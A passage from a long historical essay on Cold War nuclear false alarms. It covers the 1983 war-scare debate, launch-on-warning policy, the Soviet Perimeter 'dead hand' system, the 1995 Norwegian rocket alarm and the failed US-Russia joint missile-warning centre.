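Miles thinks there was no war scare. He notes that the claim of a near-catastrophe rests largely on Gordievsky, who repeated it several times, and that no one has found a copy of the alarming telegram Gordievsky remembered. Miles uses East German and Czechoslovak archives to show that the Soviet Union's allies knew the script in advance. According to an East German report, the rehearsal of nuclear war did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers also monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order to fire.

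RYaN was also less advanced than Gordievsky's account suggested. Miles describes it as a research project whose managers were still arguing about which signs to include. They did not settle the final list of 292 signs until 1986.

Mark Kramer, another historian of the Cold War, looked at what the Politburo discussed after the exercise. Its first meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. On 24 November the members talked mainly about the economy, and also decided not to shoot down foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in September, so one would expect a similar meeting if its members had feared a nuclear attack.

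Miles writes that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day NATO's script turned to nuclear weapons, and argues that a frightened government would have stayed on guard. But according to the board's review, the grounding of flights lasted until 10 November. The alert's start is also puzzling, because the order to the squadrons in East Germany came five days before Able Archer began. Some accounts date the exercise from 2 November, which would remove the gap, but Jones corrected that date from an Air Force report in Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017). The Soviet air force may have been reacting to NATO's larger autumn manoeuvres, or taking extra care around the national holiday on 7 November.

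Miles also relies on retired Soviet officials who did not remember Able Archer as important, or did not remember it at all. The National Security Archive responds that Soviet analysts at the time called the exercise Autumn Forge 83, the name of the whole series, so the name Able Archer may have meant little to the officials. This is only a partial answer, because East German intelligence had been using the name Able Archer since at least 1981, and some of the officials denied that there had been any war scare.

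The two sides are partly talking about different people. Soviet air commanders in East Germany and Poland clearly took precautions that went beyond the usual response to an exercise, but the evidence that the Politburo feared an attack that week is much weaker. Miles (2021) made the same case again in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, a month after the release of Perroots's memo.

### What changed Reagan's mind?

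Ronald Reagan's beliefs may matter more to the history of arms control. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan's policy towards Moscow softened in January 1984, more than a year before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and that fear of accidental nuclear war was a main reason.

Reagan's diary gives this some support. On 16 November 1983 he wrote about opening a direct line to the Soviets outside the bureaucracy. Two days later he wrote that they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them the United States had no such intention. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about relations with Moscow. In June, while considering a meeting with Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us & think we are a threat". Later that month he read a CIA memo about unusual Soviet military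 activity and called the events "really scary". In his memoirs he recalled being surprised that many Soviet leaders were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans", and said this made him more eager to meet one of them alone.

None of these passages mentions Able Archer, but Reagan could not discuss classified information in his memoirs. The dates are a bigger problem. According to Jones and colleagues, the president's daily intelligence briefing did not mention the exercise or the Soviet reaction while the exercise was going on. The report about Soviet aircraft in Poland arrived two weeks after Reagan called the Soviets paranoid, so he probably formed that view from other sources, such as Soviet protests about the new American missiles in Europe.

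Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, gave two different accounts. In a 2009 interview published by the National Security Archive, he recalled that the Soviet reaction to Able Archer was already on Reagan's mind during a trip to Asia from 8 to 14 November, and that he and Reagan had discussed it several times. But a CIA memo of December 1988, reproduced in the *Editorial Note*, records him as denying that Gordievsky's reports or the war scare had caused the change of policy. He called the January speech "a natural step in a long-planned shift" and said Reagan had always intended to build up American strength first and negotiate later. The 1988 account is closer to the events and fits the intelligence record better. But McFarlane had a motive to present the policy as planned, since the alternative was that Soviet complaints had worked.

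Other things were frightening Reagan in the same weeks. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* notes that he received his first briefing on the plans for nuclear war and watched *The Day After*, a television film about the destruction of a town in Kansas. On 10 October, four weeks before Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the film "left me greatly depressed".

Even if Miles is right about Moscow, the scare could have affected Washington. Torigian (2021) notes in *Article Review 1024* that Miles himself writes in his book that Reagan's belief in Soviet fear helped push him towards a more stable relationship. This seems the most defensible version of the argument, but it concerns Soviet fear in general, and the exercise was at most one of several reasons Reagan had to believe in it.

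### The treaty on intermediate-range missiles

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Popular accounts often present it as the eventual result of the 1983 scare.

The central idea of the INF Treaty predated the 1983 scare. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its equivalents, and formal talks began that month. Soviet negotiators walked out on 23 November 1983, 12 days after Able Archer, because the West German parliament had just voted to accept the American missiles. Negotiations resumed in March 1985, when Gorbachev took power, but made little progress on these missiles until he agreed in February 1987 to settle the issue separately from the dispute over missile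 defences.

The INF Treaty made false alarms less dangerous in one respect. It eliminated the American Pershing II missile, which could reach Moscow from West Germany in about 10 minutes, compared with about half an hour for a missile from Montana. This gave Soviet leaders more time to check a warning. But the treaty did not cover long-range missiles, the kind Petrov's satellites had reported coming from Montana. It also did not regulate military exercises, so it could not prevent anyone from misreading another one like Able Archer.

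An agreement signed in Stockholm in September 1986 came closer to that. It required 35 countries to announce large military activities in Europe 42 days in advance. However, governments had decided two months before Able Archer to hold the talks. The rules were also based on the number of troops and tanks in the field, so an exercise for headquarters alone would not have had to be announced.

There were also strong rival causes. E-International Relations, an academic website, credits European peace movements and the change of Soviet leadership with defusing the crisis over the missiles. Gorbachev's role is easier to show, because the talks stalled before he took power and succeeded after he changed the Soviet position. The peace movements did not stop the American missiles from arriving, but they helped make a proposal to abolish them politically attractive.

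Reagan's belief that the Soviets were afraid may have made him more willing to talk when Gorbachev came to power. If so, the scare was a small cause of their meetings and a smaller one of the treaty. In July 1987, during the last months of the negotiations, Reagan met the defector Gordievsky. His diary entry about the meeting dealt mostly with Gordievsky's wife and two daughters, who were still in the Soviet Union.

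## Did fear of a mistaken launch restrain automated retaliation?

No treaty limits how far a government may automate the decision to launch nuclear missiles, and the pledges of human control that several governments have made since 2022 are not legally binding. Still, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union is known to have automated the whole decision. Soviet engineers designed a fully automatic system, but military chiefs rejected it, apparently because they feared it could start a war by mistake.

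Automation was tempting because missiles in silos cannot move, and the other side knows where they are. Leaders who wait for the first explosions before responding may lose most of these missiles, and perhaps their own lives. If they fire on a warning, a false alarm could start a war. They can recall bombers but not missiles, so some American planners already doubted around 1960 that anyone should launch missiles on a warning alone.

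A 1975 RAND report, summarised by the National Security Archive, estimated that Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type, would be high in the air about seven minutes after the president decided to launch. If satellites gave 25 minutes of warning, that left 18 minutes to check the data, reach the president and decide. A submarine attack could leave far less time. In one scenario that Pentagon analysts studied in 1981, the American command system came under attack only three and a half minutes after the first missile left the water. Replacing people with machines could save some of those minutes, but people had caught the errors in 1979 and 1980.

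### Launch on warning enters the American war plan

American officials had argued about launch on warning for two decades before those alarms. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy, reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never do it while he was in office, even if the country needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. In 1969 a White House analyst, Lawrence Lynn, told Kissinger that half of the initial reports from one type of long-range radar were false, a practical reason for caution. But he also reported that the new warning satellites might produce only one false alarm a year.

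Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aerospace company, were more confident, calling the chance that two different kinds of sensor would give matching false alarms at the same time "infinitesimal". The chance is that small only if the errors are independent, but a single fault in the computers that handle the data can imitate reports from several sensors at once.

Fear of controversy restrained the Pentagon in one case. In the mid-1970s the Air Force wanted to fire a test missile from California in response to a satellite signal, to prove that it could launch on warning. An official who supported the idea warned that it could provoke "emotional responses in Congress", and the deputy defence secretary, Robert Ellsworth, cancelled the test.

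The planning continued out of public view. In June 1978 Pentagon analysts concluded that a credible option to launch under attack might deter the Soviet Union. They added that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Harold Brown accepted the option as a stopgap until the missiles were less vulnerable. It entered the war plan on 1 October 1979, at first for Minuteman missiles only. Odom doubted that the warning system was good enough. He also objected to the targets, because the missiles would hit silos that the Soviets had already emptied, and their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving later.

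The simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens less than six weeks after the option took effect. Carter's targeting directive of July 1980 said that launch on warning was not American policy, but it kept plans for it available. During the 1980s, planners expanded the option to include bombers and submarine missiles. If the alarm had restrained them, they would probably have withdrawn the option or added conditions to it.

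The alarms may have affected the public argument more. On 24 June 1980, less than three weeks after the last alarm, the *Washington Post* published an article on the growing risk of accidental war by Fred Iklé, a former head of the US arms control agency. Iklé argued against launch under attack, which the physicist Richard Garwin had recently defended as a way to strengthen deterrence.

Iklé soon joined the Reagan administration, whose directive on nuclear planning was somewhat more cautious than Carter's. It said the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", and that bombers, which could turn back, should take off on a warning. But Reagan wanted Soviet planners to remain unsure of what the United States would do. A public promise or a treaty commitment to wait for explosions before retaliating would have removed that uncertainty.

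### Do people decide, or only approve?

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, was the most persistent critic of launch on warning, which he recalled practising a hundred times. He argued that once the option was in the war plan, older safeguards weakened, above all the requirement to confirm that an attack was under way or had already landed. The Joint Chiefs' definition of launch under attack supports his argument, since it describes a launch after warning but "prior to first impact", without waiting for an explosion. Blair also wrote a study of the command system for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which the Pentagon classified so highly that the National Security Archive has been unable to find it.

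Brown's assurance about "human safeguards" addressed the fear that a computer could fire the missiles by itself, but Blair worried that people might carry out a rehearsed procedure that a computer had started, with too little time to question it. Officers did question the computers in 1979 and 1980, but they did so in peacetime, with no other sign of an attack, and nobody had to decide whether to launch.

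Brown could also speak only for the American side. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might put their own on alert and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed defence official would not rule this out and said he hoped the Soviets had similar safeguards.

### The lawsuits of Clifford Johnson

Some Americans tried to restrain automation through their own courts and legislature. Clifford Johnson, a Californian with a background in computing, sued Defence Secretary Weinberger to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional. A federal court dismissed the case in July 1984, and Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued the appeal a year later. Her first main argument, according to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit's *Clifford Johnson v. Caspar Weinberger* (1985), was that only Congress can declare war,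 and a launch in response to a mistaken signal would start one without its consent. Her second was that the constitution gives command of the armed forces to the president, who cannot delegate it to a computer. She said Congress could meet the first objection by approving the policy, but not the second.

The NORAD alarms clearly played a part here. Johnson attached Hart and Goldwater's report to his complaint. Brisson presented the routine conferences counted in the report as thousands of false alerts, which overstated the danger.

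The government's lawyer, John Penrose, did not defend the policy. He said the issue was whether courts should decide the matter at all, not whether the policy was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. When Penrose suggested that a nuclear launch might count as military action limited in time, a judge remarked that it would be "very limited in time for everyone". But the judges were not all on Johnson's side, and one thought the ability to respond quickly would be a powerful deterrent.

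A later suit failed for a different reason. In *Clifford J. Johnson v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that Johnson had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case, because the injury he feared was hypothetical and shared by everyone else in the country. His knowledge of computers made no difference. The court said such complaints belonged with the elected branches of government, and it did not rule on whether a president may delegate a launch to a machine.

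### Computer scientists and Congress

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that computer scientists founded in California in the early 1980s, tried to influence the public and the elected branches. One of its members, Alan Borning of the University of Washington, analyzed in detail how computer failures could lead to nuclear war. His *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* begins with the false warning of 200 missiles on 3 June 1980, then covers other failures and the prospects for preventing them. But the campaign did not get launch under attack removed from the war plan.

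By then the argument had spread to missile defence. In 1983 Reagan had proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against Soviet missiles. The best time to destroy a missile is during its boost phase, while its motors are burning, or just afterwards in the post-boost phase, before it has released all its warheads. The boost phase lasts only a few minutes, so a defence that waited for orders could easily fire too late. Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to examine whether engineers could write dependable enough software for such a system.

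Congress then went further in section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987), which forbids federal agencies from supporting command systems that would let boost-phase or post-boost defences open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The act became law on 4 December 1987, four days before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty.

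Section 224 is an early but narrow legal requirement for human control. It covers defensive weapons but not the missiles that would carry out a nuclear retaliation. It also does not define an appropriate level of authority or specify whether a person must approve each shot. A commander who switched on an automatic defence during a crisis could claim to have made an affirmative human decision.

It is unclear whether the NORAD alarms influenced the clause. The alarms had shown that a warning computer could report an attack that wasn't happening, which is an obvious reason to require human approval before a weapon is fired. But the text mentions no past incident, and the dispute over SDI's software would have been reason enough for the clause. A government compilation of the law from February 2025 still includes section 224.

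### Perimeter, step by step

The Soviet Union had less time to respond to an attack than the United States and worried more about losing its leaders. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Soviet missile forces' control systems, described the problem in a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995). Satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not consider it confirmed until radars had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. The leaders might take 10 minutes to decide, their order would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles would need another 60 seconds to launch. On these figures, the missiles would launch less than three minutes before impact.

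Korobushin said that the Soviet Union had prepared to launch in that interval, but Podvig thinks it would have waited for explosions on its own territory. Korobushin may have been describing the capability that officers were trying to build, and Podvig the procedure that leaders would have followed. Either way, a plan that needed an order from Moscow would fail if the leaders died before giving one.

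The journalist David Hoffman studied the Soviet response to this fear for his book *The Dead Hand*. In an interview with Daily Kos (2009), he said that Soviet leaders began to worry in the late 1970s about a "decapitation" strike that would kill them before they could react. Carter's 1980 directive made the worry worse because it targeted the Soviet leadership and American officials leaked that fact. The Pershing II missiles in West Germany also made it worse. The Soviets responded with a system called Perimeter.

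Hoffman's account and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces, agree on most of the steps:

1. During a crisis, or at the first warning of an attack, the supreme commander gives advance permission for a retaliatory strike and has the system activated.
2. Seismic and other sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
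3. Equipment checks whether the command post has lost contact with the country's leaders.
4. If the system is on, explosions have occurred and the leaders are out of contact, three or four duty officers in a concrete sphere deep underground may order a launch.
5. They fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. For 20 to 50 minutes, the rockets broadcast the launch order and the necessary codes over the missile fields.
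6. Missiles that have survived in their silos can then launch without any action by their own crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the signal too.

The Soviet Union launched a rocket from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, on 13 November 1984. About 40 minutes later, a heavy intercontinental missile took off from a silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded both launches but could not show why the second missile had taken off. According to P. D. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, the launches seemed unexceptional at the time.

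Once the conditions were met, only the officers in the bunker could stop the process. It is uncertain how free they would have been to refuse. They would have known little beyond what their instruments showed, and they could not have telephoned Moscow to ask, because the loss of contact was one of the conditions for launch.

### The version without a crew

Soviet designers originally planned Perimeter without the officers. Under that plan, as Podvig's book describes it, leaders could activate the system on a warning and cancel it if the warning proved false. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, the command rockets would launch automatically. According to the book, the Soviet Union decided against automatic launch because leaders who were alive and wanted to cancel might be unable to stop the countdown.

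Hoffman similarly writes that the Soviets drew up plans for a fully automatic "Dead Hand" but backed off because "even they thought it was too risky" to leave the decision to computers. In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, Hoffman calls the result a semi-automatic system.

Viktor Surikov, one of the designers, said in a 1993 interview with Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed a trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors to launch the command rockets if the leaders were dead or out of contact. He said that the director of his institute and Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party secretary in charge of the arms industry, approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

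Korobushin had told the same researchers the opposite nine months earlier. He said Russia had a system "right now" that would launch its remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre were gone. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said it was switched off and would be activated only in a crisis.

Surikov is more likely to be right about the trigger, since he had designed it and had little reason to claim falsely that it was rejected. Hoffman also supports him, as does Podvig's book. Korobushin may have been referring partly to the silos, where missiles could launch without a crew, or he may have wanted to impress the Americans. Both interviews survive only as summaries based on notes, so some of the contradiction may come from the note-taking.

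The fear of a mistaken launch is well supported, but its link to Petrov's 1983 false alarm is a guess. The interviewers think Akhromeyev made the decision after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984, about a year after the alarm. He and Korobushin could well have known about it, and an officer who had just seen a computer system report sunlight as missiles had good reason to distrust an automatic trigger. But neither Surikov nor Hoffman connects the two events, and the reason given in Podvig's book, that nobody might be able to stop the countdown, does not depend on any particular accident.

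### Why no treaty covered it

American negotiators could not propose limits on Perimeter because they had never heard of it. It became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Blair described it in the *New York Times*. The *Independent* reported that other specialists thought his account unlikely but by no means impossible.

The secrecy puzzled even some of those who had worked on Perimeter, because an adversary has to know that retaliation is certain before it can be deterred. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications expert who had visited the bunkers, told Hoffman that hiding the system was "utter stupidity", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Hoffman suspects that Soviet leaders feared the United States would target Perimeter if it knew about the system, but admits he has no proof.

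Verification would have been difficult even without the secrecy. Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but a bunker where the crew decides whether to retaliate may look the same as one where a computer decides and the crew only watches. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the wiring and software of the most secret part of a country's defences, and the country could change the software after they left.

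Governments also valued their ability to retaliate. The Soviet Union saw Perimeter as insurance against an American first strike, and Washington deliberately left Moscow uncertain whether it would launch on warning. Each government could reduce its own risk of a mistaken launch by keeping people involved in the decision, without telling the other side anything. An agreement would have required both to reveal plans that they thought kept them safe.

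### Can automation make leaders more patient?

Perimeter may have made a launch after a false alarm less likely. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning no longer had to choose between firing at once and perhaps never being able to respond. The leader could activate the system and wait. If the alarm was false, there would be no explosions and so no launch, but a real attack would bring retaliation even if the leader was dead. In *Hitting the Books*, Imbrie and Buchanan quote a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces who liked the system for this reason, saying it relieved politicians and generals of a unique responsibility.

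This is a good argument as far as false alarms are concerned. A faulty chip can put missiles on a screen, but it does not both produce seismic signals and cut off communications with the Kremlin. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident near Moscow during a crisis, or terrorists set one off there, it might do both, and the system could then retaliate against a country that had not attacked. In 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation acknowledged that Perimeter had safeguards, but warned that a fully integrated system could turn "a single accident into nuclear holocaust".

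The argument also assumes that leaders would use the extra time to wait. They might instead activate the system early in a crisis and take greater risks because they felt protected. Since the United States did not know about Perimeter, it could not take the system into account in its decisions.

In 2019 two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a dead hand for the United States in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons would leave a president too little time, and suggested an AI system that would carry out responses the president had chosen in advance. A few weeks later Jack Shanahan, the general then running the Pentagon's AI centre, said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI.

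Imbrie and Buchanan give several reasons for such caution. Machine learning that excels at games or at predicting how proteins fold may still fail to recognise a nuclear attack, and engineers have no real attacks on which to train or test it. A system tuned never to miss an attack will also raise more false alarms. The United States has less need of a dead hand than the Soviet Union did, because many American warheads are on submarines that would probably survive a first strike. Whether the president and communications would survive is a more serious concern, but better communications and a clear line of succession would help without giving a machine the decision to retaliate.

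### Launch postures today

The false alarms have not led the United States or Russia to give up the option of launching early. Kimball wrote in 2019 that the American and Russian presidents could each have hundreds of warheads launched within minutes, and could retaliate before anyone had confirmed a nuclear explosion on their territory. George W. Bush had warned as a candidate that high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture in office. In 2025 the United States still had about 400 Minuteman missiles in silos, ready to launch on a president's order.

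Russia seems to have moved closer to the American position, since its doctrine now mentions launch on warning. The commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and that engineers have improved it, though he gave no technical details. It is not publicly known whether the improvements changed what the crew does.

China long kept its missiles at low readiness and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, including the one from December 2025, describe a shift towards what they call an early-warning counterstrike, in which China would fire after detecting an attack but before the first warhead exploded. China has built new warning satellites and more than 300 missile silos, which suit this approach. Some analysts cited by Imbrie and Buchanan think Chinese planners worry more about missing a real attack than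 about a false alarm. If so, they may set their warning system to react to weaker signals, which would give duty officers more false alarms to catch.

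## Did the 1995 rocket alarm and the Year 2000 bug lead to shared missile warning?

On 25 January 1995 a Russian early-warning radar detected a large rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast and raised an alarm. The rocket carried instruments for studying the northern lights. The alarm was in the news the same day, whereas the Soviet alarm of 1983 had stayed secret for ten years. American officials mentioned the 1995 alarm three and a half years later, when the United States and Russia agreed to share data from their warning systems.

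### The letter from Oslo

Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December 1994, its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that scientists would fire three rockets from the Andøya range, in the far north, between 15 January and 10 February. The ministry did not give an exact day because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions, but it gave the hours and the areas where each stage would fall so that ships could keep clear. It said no reply was necessary, so Norway did not learn whether the message had reached any radar operators.

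Podvig thinks the most likely explanation is that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, never received the notice. The rocket's size may have made things worse. Norwegian scientists had launched 607 rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum, but this one was much bigger than the others. It was a four-stage Black Brant XII, about as large as a Trident II, an American submarine missile. The letter named the model but didn't mention that it was larger than the earlier rockets.

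The rocket flew towards the North Pole and rose to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of the radar at Olenegorsk, near the Norwegian border. *A close call*, a page from the American television series Frontline, describes the radar crew watching the object split into several parts, as a Trident missile would when releasing its warheads. Even a single missile could worry Russian officers, because they thought an attacker might begin by exploding one warhead at high altitude to blind their radars.

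### How far did the alarm go?

In the most alarming version, the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the radar crew alerted a duty general, who passed the warning to the three "nuclear briefcases", communication terminals belonging to Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men held an emergency conference and followed the rocket on their screens. After about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before they would have had to decide on a response, they realised that it was harmless. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

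Yeltsin was the first to tell the briefcase story. The day after the launch, on a visit to Lipetsk, he told reporters that he had used his briefcase for the first time. The Independent's *How Boris saved the Kremlin* reported soon afterwards that some Western military observers in Moscow thought he had made it up. He had a motive, because the Russian army was doing badly in Chechnya and he was tired of reading that it was weak. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), which collects Russian and Western accounts, says the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* also suspected him of using the rocket for propaganda. The early-warning troops had a motive too, because another branch of the military wanted to take them over and a dramatic alarm showed how useful they were.

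Podvig has found no disinterested source to confirm that anyone activated the briefcases on the day of the alarm. There is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day. Even if the leaders did hold a conference, the standard procedure would have allowed them at most to switch on the launch network, and there is no account of them doing so. Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rate the incident's danger "3 out of 10".

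Yeltsin's own boasting supports the calmer version. He said that the military knew the rocket's speed, course and landing point within a minute, which would have left little reason to consider retaliating. He may have been exaggerating, but then the story of the briefcase is just as doubtful.

Norwegian officials heard about the alarm through confusing reports. The Russian news agency Interfax, citing the Defence Ministry, reported that Russian forces had shot down an incoming missile. Russia had no missile defences in the area, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later, but the report had already briefly shaken the currency markets. Hours after that, ministry sources still said it was "too soon to tell" whether someone had been testing Russia's radar, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Norway later changed its procedure for announcing launches, a change that did not require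 a treaty.

### Why share warnings?

On 2 September 1998, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin signed a statement in Moscow promising a continuous exchange of data on missile and space launches. The preamble to the *Joint Statement on the Exchange of Information on Missile Launches* (1998), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, gives two reasons: the spread of missiles to other countries and the need to prevent a launch caused by a false warning. It mentions no particular incident.

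The day before the signing, Robert Bell, a security adviser to Clinton, did mention the 1995 alarm. He told reporters that the Russian command system "appeared to have been temporarily confused" that January (White House, *Press Briefing by Robert Bell*, 1998). He said shared data mattered all the more because Russia's own warning system was short of money, kept breaking down and was losing its radars in neighbouring countries. Russia had closed its radar at Skrunda, in Latvia, the day before the briefing.

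Russia's missile warning system had seriously decayed. Bruce Blair, the critic of launch on warning, wrote in a paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States that only three of Russia's nine modern radars were working at all. Two of the nine positions for satellites watching American and Chinese missile fields were empty. No Russian satellite covered the oceans, so an officer who saw a radar track rising from the Norwegian Sea had no satellite data to check it against.

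American satellites can detect a launch anywhere on earth. Forden and colleagues argue that their most important service so far has been to assure leaders that nobody has launched anything. In 1995 the satellites should have been able to show Russian officers that the rocket came from a range on land, not a submarine.

A Russian officer would still have to decide whether to believe the American answer, as with the code messages of 1976. Each country would process its own data before sharing it. When a reporter asked Bell whether either side could hold something back, he would not speculate. Shared data would be most convincing about launches by third countries.

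The decay of the Russian system is a strong alternative explanation for the agreement, but it is hard to separate from the 1995 alarm. Worn-out equipment did not cause the alarm, since the Olenegorsk radar correctly detected a real rocket and the failure was in passing on a letter. But politicians could easily understand the alarm, and it gave them a reason to care about a technical problem that might otherwise have interested only specialists.

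An American official gave a similar answer in June 2000, when a reporter asked whether the Norwegian rocket had been the motive. According to the American Presidency Project's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement*, he said it "did spark broader interest" but was not the only source, because the two sides had been discussing the idea since the early 1990s. The alarm probably made an existing proposal a higher priority.

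### A room in Colorado

The 1998 statement left open whether the two countries would build a joint centre, but the Year 2000 bug soon gave them a reason to set one up quickly. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. According to another paper for the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, such errors could disrupt the collection and processing of warning data in both countries.

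A realistic worry was that the bug would make Russian screens go blank or show nonsense, leaving officers unsure whether anyone was attacking. Few specialists expected it to fire missiles. Blair thought a false signal was more likely than usual to set off a launch on New Year's Eve, but that this should still be "a case of fail safe and not fail deadly" (The Washington Times, 1999). The Pentagon said there was no danger of an accidental launch, but it proposed a temporary joint centre because the permanent one could not be ready in time. Russia had agreed by late February 1999 (Garamone, 1999, *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*).

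The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability occupied part of an office building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. From 30 December, crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators watched the screens around the clock, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). All their data came from American sensors through NORAD's nearby headquarters. If a launch appeared, the officers would discuss it and report to Moscow over a secure telephone line. If Russia's own system failed, officers there could use the same line to ask their colleagues in Colorado what the American screens showed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*.

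Nineteen Russian officers were at the centre for the New Year despite the quarrel between Washington and Moscow over the war in Chechnya, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. The bug produced no false warning of an attack. American sensors did detect real missiles on New Year's Eve, when Russian forces fired three short-range Scuds at Chechnya. The centre closed in mid-January.

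The temporary centre showed that officers from the two countries could keep watch together, and it let them test displays and procedures for the permanent centre. It can't be credited with preventing a war, because the feared failure never happened.

### The plan for Moscow

On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Yeltsin's successor, Vladimir Putin, signed a memorandum on a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) described the centre as building on the success in Colorado. The memorandum's preamble no longer mentioned the spread of missiles and gave the danger of false warnings as the reason for the centre.

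Sixteen Americans and seventeen Russians would take turns on duty for at least ten years. They would watch two sets of screens, one for each country's data. Within about a minute, each side would show where and when a missile had taken off, its general type and direction, and where and when it was expected to land. If a track puzzled a Russian officer, he could ask an American he worked with every day, and each could telephone senior commanders in his own country.

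This plan was narrower than the one Bell had described, which covered launches worldwide. Each country would report its own launches, but it had to report another country's only if the missile might pass over Russia or the United States. Reporting was optional for other launches that the partner might misread. Journalists noticed that these rules might not have covered the Norwegian rocket, which had flown away from Russia and had not seemed ambiguous to anyone in the West.

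The American official answered that "we specifically tried to capture that kind of an incident", and that launches near Russia's borders would generally deserve a report. This answer is the best evidence that the 1995 alarm influenced an agreement, because it concerns how the negotiators wrote a particular rule. The rule was weak, since it relied on American officers to guess what might frighten Russian officers.

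Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, signed a second memorandum on 16 December 2000 that dealt more directly with the problem of the lost letter. It expanded the system of launch notices that the two countries had used since 1988 and placed it in the Moscow centre, according to the Acronym Institute's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000). Officers who detected a rocket could then check it against the announced launches immediately, without waiting for a foreign ministry to forward a letter. Norway was not a party, but the two governments intended to open the system to other countries once it was working between the two of them.

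### Taxes, liability and a drunken visitor

The Moscow centre never opened. In a Fox News report from about 2001, the Pentagon official Philip Jamison blamed the delay on Russia's insistence that the United States pay taxes on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction work. He thought testing could begin at the end of 2002 if the two sides settled both issues within two months.

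Jamison was still negotiating in 2008. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), confirms that taxes and liability had held up both memoranda since 2000. The chief Russian lawyer, Alexander Bavykin, asked what damage the Americans had in mind. They suggested a drunken visitor who destroyed the computers, an accident in the car park, and a design fault that made a terrorist attack worse.

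The Americans wanted to reuse the liability rules from a 2006 agreement on disposing of plutonium. Bavykin objected that the centre would contain no nuclear material, and said his ministry could not justify immunity for private firms to the Russian parliament. By the end of the day the delegations had provisionally agreed that the governments would not sue each other, but they still disagreed about American contractors. They discussed meeting again in early August, the month Russia went to war with Georgia.

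Disputes over car parks and import taxes alone seem unlikely to have stopped a project meant to prevent nuclear war. The two governments had agreed on liability for plutonium, where the risks were far greater. They also had practical reasons to finish the centre. Blair told The Christian Science Monitor in 2004 (*US and Russia nukes*) that the American and Russian systems together would detect launches 20 to 70 percent better than either could alone.

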